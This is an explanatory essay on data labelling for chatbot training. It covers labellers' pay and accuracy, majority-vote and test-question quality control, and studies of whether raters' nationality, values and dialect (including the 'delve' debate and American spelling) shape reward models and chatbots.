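Of the Americans in the union's survey, 87% also said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for, and workers complained that the standards for judging their performance were unclear. The survey did not check anyone's labels, so it cannot show how many errors resulted. It does show that poor working conditions also exist in rich countries, so a developer who moves a job from Nairobi to Ohio may not avoid them.

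In Bangladesh, many workers train one another. The platform workers Rahman and Sultana studied copied successful sellers' job descriptions and solved problems in WhatsApp groups. This can quickly spread either good technique or a misreading of the instructions. When labellers share a misreading, their agreement will look like evidence that they are right.

Better instructions may reduce errors more cheaply than better pay. In an experiment with 307 people who labelled images, *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) compared explicit rules with broad standards that left more to the labeller's judgement. People given rules were 14% more accurate. The most accurate group, at 86.7%, had both rules and a bonus for accuracy, but rules alone improved accuracy more than the bonus did for a given amount of labour. Requesters can only write such rules if they already know what the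 right answer is, so rules would help more in deciding whether a photograph contains a bicycle than whether a chatbot's condolences sound sincere.

### How good were Anthropic's labels?

Bai and colleagues tried recruiting from Mechanical Turk's general and international workforce and found the quality "considerably lower". They say they relied on spot checks and made no systematic study, but people sometimes cite the finding as evidence against foreign labellers.

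The groups compared also differed in both nationality and qualification. Anthropic's regular workers were Americans with the Masters Qualification, while the general workforce included newcomers and people with poor approval records. A fair test of nationality would compare Americans and foreigners with the same qualification. The spot checks were mostly of workers' writing, so someone with awkward English could have failed them and still been a good judge of answers. Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig found more consistent survey data from American workers than from others, but language may explain that difference as well.

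Nor did American workers with the qualification agree closely with the researchers. On about 320 pairs of answers, Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers chose the same one about 63% of the time, when coin-tossing would have produced 50%. If the researchers were always right, the workers were wrong on 37% of the pairs. If both sides made independent mistakes at the same rate, each was right about 75.5% of the time:

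0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63

Some of the disagreement may have arisen because Anthropic let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model scored several points lower on it than on the full test set.

The 63% is 11 points below the agreement between OpenAI's researchers and the WebGPT contractors. The contractors' hourly wage may be one reason for the gap, but it is probably not the main one, because OpenAI also screened and monitored them more closely and gave them a different task.

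Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. This makes sense if many of the workers' errors were random, because a model trained on thousands of choices can learn the common pattern without reproducing much of the noise.

Bai and colleagues noticed that workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work, although the instructions said that lying isn't helpful. One click would have exposed the fabrication, but Mechanical Turk workers earned nothing extra for clicking, and the researchers had not expected them to check many facts. Nobody tested whether higher pay would have changed this, and an explicit instruction to open every link might have worked better. A reward model trained on these choices may learn to score an answer higher for containing a link, whether or not the link works.

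The reward models did show a related weakness. In one test, they strongly preferred a polished but subtly wrong explanation of American presidential elections to an answer that admitted ignorance. The workers' carelessness may not be to blame, because the researchers wrote both answers by hand, which made them unlike the model-written text in the training data. But workers who reward confident answers without checking them would teach a model the same preference.

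### When labellers use chatbots

Workers paid per task also have a reason to use a chatbot, since it can write a paragraph in seconds. A 2023 Swiss study estimated that between 33% and 46% of workers used one for a writing task on Mechanical Turk. That range comes from a single task, and a chatbot saves less time when the worker only has to tick a box.

Higher pay has an uncertain effect on cheating. It gives workers more to lose if the requester catches them, but also more to gain from finishing quickly. Hourly pay weakens the incentive to hurry, but workers could still let a chatbot do the work while they rest.

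When labellers copy answers from a chatbot, the effect on accuracy depends on whether the chatbot is right. Suppose five people label each item, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right 94% of the time. Now suppose two of the five paste in answers from the same chatbot, which is roughly the share the Swiss estimate implies. The majority will be right more than 99% of the time when the chatbot is right, but only 51% of the time when it is wrong, because the other three must then all be right to outvote it.

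Today's chatbots are much better than those of 2023, so answers that workers paste from them may well contain fewer errors on factual questions than the workers' own. A more accurate chatbot doesn't help on matters of taste, where the developer wants to know what people prefer. If a developer pays people to say which of two condolence messages they find more comforting, and a chatbot makes the choice instead, the developer learns nothing about people.

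### Which errors does quality control remove?

Asking several people to label each item and taking the majority answer reduces errors that they make independently. If each person has a 70% chance of being right on every item, a majority of five will be wrong on 16% of items and a majority of 15 on only 5%. In practice, majority votes can do much worse. *Enhancing big data in the social sciences with crowdsourcing* describes a task in which Mechanical Turk workers answered yes-or-no questions about mental health websites. Individual workers were right between 63% and 82% of the time, depending on the version of the task. A majority vote would still have been wrong on 31% of items by the standard of three trained researchers, so many workers must have answered the same questions incorrectly.

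Adding votes makes an error more likely when most labellers share it, because a larger panel more reliably reflects the majority view of the workforce. If 60% of the available labellers misread a sarcastic comment, a majority vote of five will get it wrong 68% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 will get it wrong 85% of the time.

Test questions with known answers are better at catching people who guess. If a requester requires at least eight right answers to ten yes-or-no questions, someone who guesses has about a 5% chance of passing, while someone who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance. Tests can also catch errors that workers share, but only those the requester has thought of. Once it knew about the problem, Anthropic could have planted answers with dead links and dropped the workers who chose them. But a requester who misreads an idiom the same way the workers do will write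 the wrong answer into the test.

Workers who use chatbots can get past both test questions and agreement checks. A worker who pastes in a chatbot's answers will pass any test the chatbot can pass, and several such workers will agree with one another. Questions that chatbots get wrong and attentive people get right would expose these workers, but such questions become harder to write as models improve.

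Some payment schemes directly reward workers for agreeing with each other. In an experiment on Mechanical Turk, *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* found that workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting what other workers would answer. This works well if most workers will get the answer right when they think about it. But if 60% of workers misread a sarcastic comment, a worker who understands it and can guess how the others will read it earns more by giving the wrong label.

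## Do labellers' values and language habits show up in the trained model?

In one small experiment, training the same language models on different people's ratings produced slightly different models. But the chatbots most people have used lean towards Western views and American spelling, even though many labellers live in Asia, Africa or Latin America. Labellers seem able to influence a model without being the main source of its values.

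### Possible sources of a model's values

If labellers' values and language habits affect the trained model, a chatbot rated mostly by Filipinos, Bangladeshis or Kenyans should move towards the opinions and English common in those countries as the developer trains it on their ratings.

The text a model learns from in pretraining, before anyone rates its answers, could matter more than the labellers do. A chatbot would then resemble the people who write web pages and books. Chatbots built on the same base model (the model after pretraining) would share opinions even if different people had rated them. The developer's guidelines could also pull the chatbot towards the developer's views, wherever the labellers lived. Screening labellers could have the same effect, since OpenAI favoured candidates for InstructGPT labelling who agreed with its researchers. If the developer gets its feedback from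 another AI model, the chatbot should resemble that model.

Several of these explanations can fit the same chatbot. A young graduate in Manila may have much the same politics as a researcher in San Francisco, so a chatbot could have learned its liberal views from either. A test that isolates the labellers' effect would keep the base model, questions, answers and instructions the same and change only the labellers.

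### Same models, different raters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues came close to such a test. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers to prompts about gender, using a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They then trained seven language models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, such as men and women. They used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model from preference data without a separate reward model.

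The raters' backgrounds had measurable effects, but so did the way the researchers collected and combined the ratings:

| What changed | Quality measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White people's ratings instead of Black people's | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Five-point ratings instead of yes or no | Toxicity | −0.044 |
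| Every rating kept instead of a majority vote | Toxicity | −0.084 |

Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training. The models trained on women's and men's ratings differed by about a seventh of that. Taking a majority vote instead of keeping every rating made more than twice as much difference as the raters' gender.

Conservatives rated the answers as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than white participants did. Yet the models trained on conservatives' or Black participants' ratings gave less emotionally aware answers. A likely reason is that generous raters accept answers that stricter raters would mark down, so training changes the model less. Toxicity followed the same pattern. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and the models trained on men's ratings were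 more toxic. If one country's labellers call fewer comments offensive, a chatbot trained on their labels should be more likely to write comments that others find offensive.

The effects did not appear to spread from the quality labellers rated to other qualities. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from those trained on men's (*p* = 0.86), and training on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness did not significantly change toxicity (*p* = 0.50). A small effect of this kind could have gone undetected, but labellers in this experiment seem to have passed on only their standard for the quality they rated.

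The result is less secure than the agreement among seven models suggests. All seven learned from the same ratings, so their agreement does not show that another thousand raters would have produced the same differences. The 1,761 answers had only about three raters each, so men and women often rated different answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models. Its scores agreed with human experts' judgements 85% of the time, but if it scores emotional awareness more as white or liberal raters do, the models trained on those raters' ratings had an advantage.

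Ali and colleagues' experiment shows that labellers' backgrounds can affect a model, but it gives no estimate for nationality because they did not train separate models on American and German ratings. Even if they had, a comparison of two rich Western countries would be weak evidence about labellers in Kenya or the Philippines.

### Chatbots' opinions before and after training

Earlier studies compared finished chatbots with opinion polls. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. A score of 1 would be a perfect match. Two of OpenAI's models show how the pattern differed after training on human feedback:

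| Group of Americans | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (trained on feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The feedback-trained model matched all four groups less well, but the drop was only 0.053 for liberals, compared with 0.111 for very conservative people. Part of the overall drop came from overconfidence. On most questions the model put more than 99% of the probability on one answer, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, although liberals disagree with one another far more than that.

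OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest in opinion to liberal, well-educated and well-paid Americans. This profile partly matches the InstructGPT labellers, who were mostly young graduates. Santurkar and colleagues note the resemblance but warn that it does not establish a cause, because OpenAI has not published who labelled the data for its commercial models.

The labellers' nationalities match the models' opinions less well. About a fifth of the InstructGPT labellers who gave a nationality were from Bangladesh, a mostly Muslim country, but the trained models' opinions were closer to those of non-religious Americans and followers of religions other than Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism. American Muslims are a poor substitute for Bangladeshis, but this result counts against the idea that labellers' origins shape a model's opinions. AI21's feedback-trained model kept roughly the same profile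 as the base models, so human feedback does not always make a model more liberal.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) compared five of OpenAI's GPT models with surveys from 107 countries and territories. The models' values were closest to those of English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe, and furthest from those of African and Islamic countries. The paper suggests that human feedback may have helped make GPT-3.5-turbo more secular. But GPT-4 was close to the global average on that measure, and GPT-4-turbo was more traditional. Labellers could explain these reversals only if OpenAI changed its workforce or its use of feedback between models, which the comparison cannot test.

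In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) studied chatbots built on two open base models, Llama 2 and Mistral, at several stages of training, which makes it easier to see when a model's views change. They used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. The base version of Llama 2 agreed with Nigerians 2.5 percentage points more than with Americans, while the chat version agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. The tilt towards Americans over Jordanians grew from 0.3 points in the base version to 4.5 in the chat version, and over the Chinese from 1.4 to 3.1.

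All four chatbots in the study moved towards American opinion relative to Jordanian, Chinese and Nigerian opinion. Only Llama 2's chat version had learned from human preferences, while GPT-4 had supplied the preferences for the other three. A chatbot can therefore shift towards American opinion without labellers choosing between its answers. Labellers' nationality could still have affected those three chatbots, but only indirectly through GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback.

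Ryan and colleagues also tested how well the models followed different kinds of English. The models had to guess a secret word from transcripts of a game in which American, Indian or Nigerian players gave hints. Both base models were right less than a tenth of the time for all three groups. When developers fine-tuned Mistral on example conversations to make a chatbot called OpenChat, accuracy rose by 36.3 points for American players, 27.9 for Nigerians and 20.3 for Indians. Later training on preferences changed accuracy much less. The gap between dialects therefore came mostly from the example conversations.

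### Answers that all express the same values

More recent models also have a narrow range of values. Zhang and colleagues gave 21 leading models the everyday requests they had used in their five-country survey. Almost all the English answers favoured secular values over religious tradition, and personal freedom over security. The researchers calculated that the models' range of values covered only 41% of the people surveyed.

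Some of the same models gave more traditional and security-minded answers in Hindi. A single team of labellers is unlikely to make a model's values change with the language, although a developer might use different teams for different languages. A simpler explanation is that Hindi text expresses different values from English text, and the models learned both.

The sameness of the English answers also limits what labellers can teach a model. As mentioned earlier, only 15% of ordinary sets of four answers included a traditional one. Suppose every answer had the same independent chance *q* of being traditional. Then

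1 − (1 − *q*)⁴ = 0.15, so *q* ≈ 0.04

Only about 8% of random pairs (2 × 0.04 × 0.96) would contain one traditional and one non-traditional answer. The developer would learn almost nothing about a devout labeller's faith from the other pairs.

Zhang and colleagues tested four methods of steering or training models towards particular values. All four worked poorly when the candidate answers came from ordinary sampling, even with the answers in PRISM, which came from 21 different models. They worked much better when the researchers had asked a model for answers with diverse values. Replacing American labellers with Kenyans may therefore change a chatbot very little unless the developer also changes the answers the labellers choose from.

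### What reward models learn

Reward models show the effects of preference data more directly. Ryan and colleagues tested one called Starling with 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. On average, it scored the United States above 99.4% of other countries. For the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll of Americans, its ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the respondents' ranking.

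GPT-4 supplied the preference data for the Starling reward model, so the model's pro-American bias is not direct evidence of patriotic American labellers. The bias also did not carry over to the chatbot that developers trained with this reward model. The chatbot's ranking of countries had little in common with Starling's and closely matched those of other models built on Mistral. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions about countries did not come up in the chatbot's training, so the reward model could not change its answers to them. If so, a bias that labellers teach a reward model may not reach the chatbot unless the developer's training prompts raise the relevant subject.

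Different reward models also have similar leanings. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with the opinions of 60 groups of Americans. Some models matched people's opinions much better than others, but the groups matched best and worst were largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was especially high for income groups (0.91) and low for ethnic groups (0.30).

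On average, the seven models best matched Southerners with less formal education. People earning less than $30,000 a year also ranked high. Most InstructGPT and WebGPT labellers had degrees, so if reward models reproduced the opinions of teams like these, we would expect them to match more educated people. The results are closer to those for the base models that Santurkar and colleagues tested, which best matched people on lower incomes. Pretraining could plausibly explain both, since developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. But three of the seven models came from the same project, OpenAssistant, so some of the agreement among the seven may come from shared data or methods.

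### American spelling

Spelling is simpler to test than opinions. British spelling is standard in many English-speaking countries in Asia and Africa, including India and Nigeria. If labellers there passed on their spelling, chatbots should use British spelling more often than the text they learned from does.

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, searched for 1,813 pairs of American and British forms at each stage of a model's development. American spellings made up 73% to 87% of those found in six pretraining collections. With vocabulary included, American forms made up 76% of the matches in 21 public datasets for later training, and 81% in the preference and safety data among them. When asked for English with no variety specified, models mostly produced American English. Asking for British English reduced the American forms but did not reliably remove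 them.

Labellers therefore do not seem to have moved the models towards British English. But the public datasets do not show what Indian or Nigerian labellers would have chosen freely. Some of the data came from American workers, and a labeller who sees two answers with American spelling cannot choose British spelling. American forms were also common before labelling began, so any preference for British English would have had to outweigh them.

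### The word "delve"

The best-known claim about labellers' English is that African workers passed the word "delve" on to ChatGPT, which used it so often that many readers came to treat it as a sign of machine writing. The journalist Alex Hern made this claim in the *Guardian* in 2024, arguing that the word is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English. For the claim to be right, the word must be more common in the labellers' English, the labellers must have written it or preferred answers that contained it, and training must have turned their habit into overuse.

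There is little evidence that "delve" is especially Nigerian. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) reports that, in a large collection of online news, "delve into" was most common in places such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. Hern could still be right about office emails, which the news data doesn't cover. But none of the 18 InstructGPT labellers who gave a nationality was Nigerian, and OpenAI has not said who later labelled data for ChatGPT.

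Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT overuses in scientific summaries and looked for them in the International Corpus of English, which has separate collections for different countries. They found no sign that the words were especially common in any variety of English. This is weaker evidence about "delve" alone, because most of the collections have only about a million words. In Ugwuanyi's news data, "delve into" appeared about 1.5 times per million words before ChatGPT. Even if Nigerians used it three times as often, a million-word sample of Nigerian English would have about a 17% chance of containing two or fewer examples.

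Juzek and Ward tested whether labellers prefer words like "delve" by asking 201 people in India to choose between scientific summaries with and without them. The result was inconclusive overall, but when a summary used "delve" in its first sentence, participants chose the other version about 58% of the time. The word was notorious by then, and participants may have avoided it because it sounded like ChatGPT, a reason labellers in 2022 would not have had.

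Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, ran a larger experiment with less conspicuous words. They first gave the opening halves of 9,853 medical abstracts to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before and one from after it was trained on example answers and human preferences. The later version used "nuanced" about 51 times per million words, and the earlier one less than once. The later version used 814 words significantly more often than the earlier one, and 813 of them were also more frequent in its output than in the human-written abstracts. The overuse therefore arose after pretraining, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of the preferences from that of the example answers.

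The researchers then recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, to choose between pairs of summaries with many or few of these words. They left out any summary that contained "delve" or another notorious word. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 choices, and 52.4% favoured the version with more of the overused words.

Juzek and Ward report this small preference as highly significant, but their main test treats the choices as independent, although the same people judged many pairs and there were only 30 pairs. Their second analysis allows for this repetition. It gives the same estimate of 52.4%, with a standard error that works out at about 1.6 points. The preference is then only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, so it could be due to chance. (The paper's very small *p*-value for that analysis appears to compare the estimate with zero,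 when an even split would be 50%.)

Even if the preference is real, it doesn't support Hern's explanation, because the study had no comparison group. All the participants came from regions where companies often recruit labellers, and Americans or Britons might have chosen the same way. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried labellers anywhere may take formal vocabulary as a sign of quality. Labellers also tend to be young, and almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so age could also explain a preference for them.

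A preference this small could still be enough to cause overuse. In the standard theory of RLHF, training changes the relative chances of two answers as follows:

trained odds of A over B = original odds × e^((*r*(A) − *r*(B))/*β*), where *r* is the reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model

If a word raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 52.4%, it adds about 0.096 to the reward. Training would then make the word about 2.6 times as likely with *β* at 0.1, and about 120 times as likely with *β* at 0.02. Real training usually stops before reaching this theoretical result, and the reward model may not detect such a slight preference. But the formula shows why a chatbot's habits can be much stronger than those of any labeller. The formula also applies to opinions if the answers differ in opinion.

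The Nigerian explanation has also affected people who never labelled data. In a 2024 post viewed more than 17 million times, the investor Paul Graham wrote that "delve" in an email was a sign of ChatGPT. Nigerians and others replied that they had learned such words at school. Ugwuanyi argues that treating the word as both African and artificial casts suspicion on people who write this way themselves. He also describes a test in which ChatGPT-4, asked to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English, borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin. This is only one example, but a model that had absorbed the formal English of Nigerian labellers should have done better.

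### Written principles and feedback from AI

Developers can avoid much of the variation between labellers by writing down what they want. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the developer lists principles and a model uses them to produce or judge answers. In a common version that Chalkidis describes, a model writes one answer when given the principles and another without them, and the developer trains the chatbot to favour the first. No labeller chooses between the two answers, so a labeller's nationality has no direct effect on the result.

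The principles are usually broad. All the developers that Chalkidis surveyed wanted models to be helpful, harmless and truthful, but they rarely explained which aim should take priority when two conflict. If a user asks for frank criticism of a religion, one model might treat a blunt answer as truthful and another as harmful. When the principle doesn't settle the matter, the outcome depends on the grading model's own training. Starling's bias towards the United States may have arisen this way, since it is very unlikely that a developer asked GPT-4 to favour one country.

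Human labellers also have trouble with vague guidelines, but they at least disagree with one another. A single grading model tends to resolve an ambiguity the same way every time, so the effective number of labellers is close to one, in the sense used earlier for heavy contributors, however many answers the model grades.

The effects of guidelines and screening are harder to separate from those of labellers' own values, because a client can drop labellers who disagree with it, as in the earlier example about jokes. To isolate the effect of guidelines, a developer could ask labellers in two countries to choose between the same pairs of answers, giving half of each group a detailed manual and the other half none. If models trained on the two countries' choices differed only when the labellers had no manual, the guidelines would be overriding the labellers' values.

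### Do human preferences still matter in 2026?

Chatbots trained on people's ratings became good at sounding clever without becoming reliable enough for much professional work, according to 凤凰网. Developers have since spent billions of dollars on professionals who write rubrics, the detailed criteria for a good answer. A labeller's choice between two answers affects one comparison, but a rubric writer's judgement can affect every answer the model gives to the same question during training, especially if another model does the marking.

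Suppose a doctor writes a 20-point rubric for grading answers to a question about headaches, with three points for advising the user to see a doctor. An otherwise perfect answer without that advice scores 17. If many rubrics reward the advice, the model will learn to include it. This may reflect medical knowledge, fear of lawsuits or the habits of one country's health system, depending on who wrote the rubrics and what the client asked for.

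When a rubric criterion leaves little to interpretation, a model that marks answers can apply it almost mechanically, so the person who wrote the rubric has most of the influence. A criterion such as "uses an appropriate tone" needs more interpretation, which depends on the marking model's own pretraining and feedback. The values of professionals who write rubrics are therefore most likely to reach the chatbot through the more specific criteria.

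People still judge tone and style directly. After her first Mercor project ended, Katya, the marketer who had lost her work to AI, assessed conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practising English. She had to judge how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. Her values could matter here, because no automatic test can settle whether a tone is suitable. She would also be guessing, as a foreigner, what suits those users, which is the reverse of the usual worry about Kenyans rating answers for Americans.

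Some of the professionals' work may itself come from chatbots. Data vendors forbid this because they sell verified human expertise, but one retail expert told Josh Dzieza that she turned to ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot after her time limit fell from eight hours a task to three and a half. She used them to find questions that a model would fail, then asked another chatbot to make the wording sound more human. Developers who buy such work may therefore be getting some of an existing model's habits along with the professional's judgement.

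Developers do not publish how much of a current model's training comes from human choices, rubrics or AI feedback, so outsiders cannot calculate how much labellers influence it. Direct human preferences probably matter most for warmth, humour and tone, where no one can write a complete list of criteria. On questions with checkable answers, a labeller's nationality should matter much less than whether the rubric is right.
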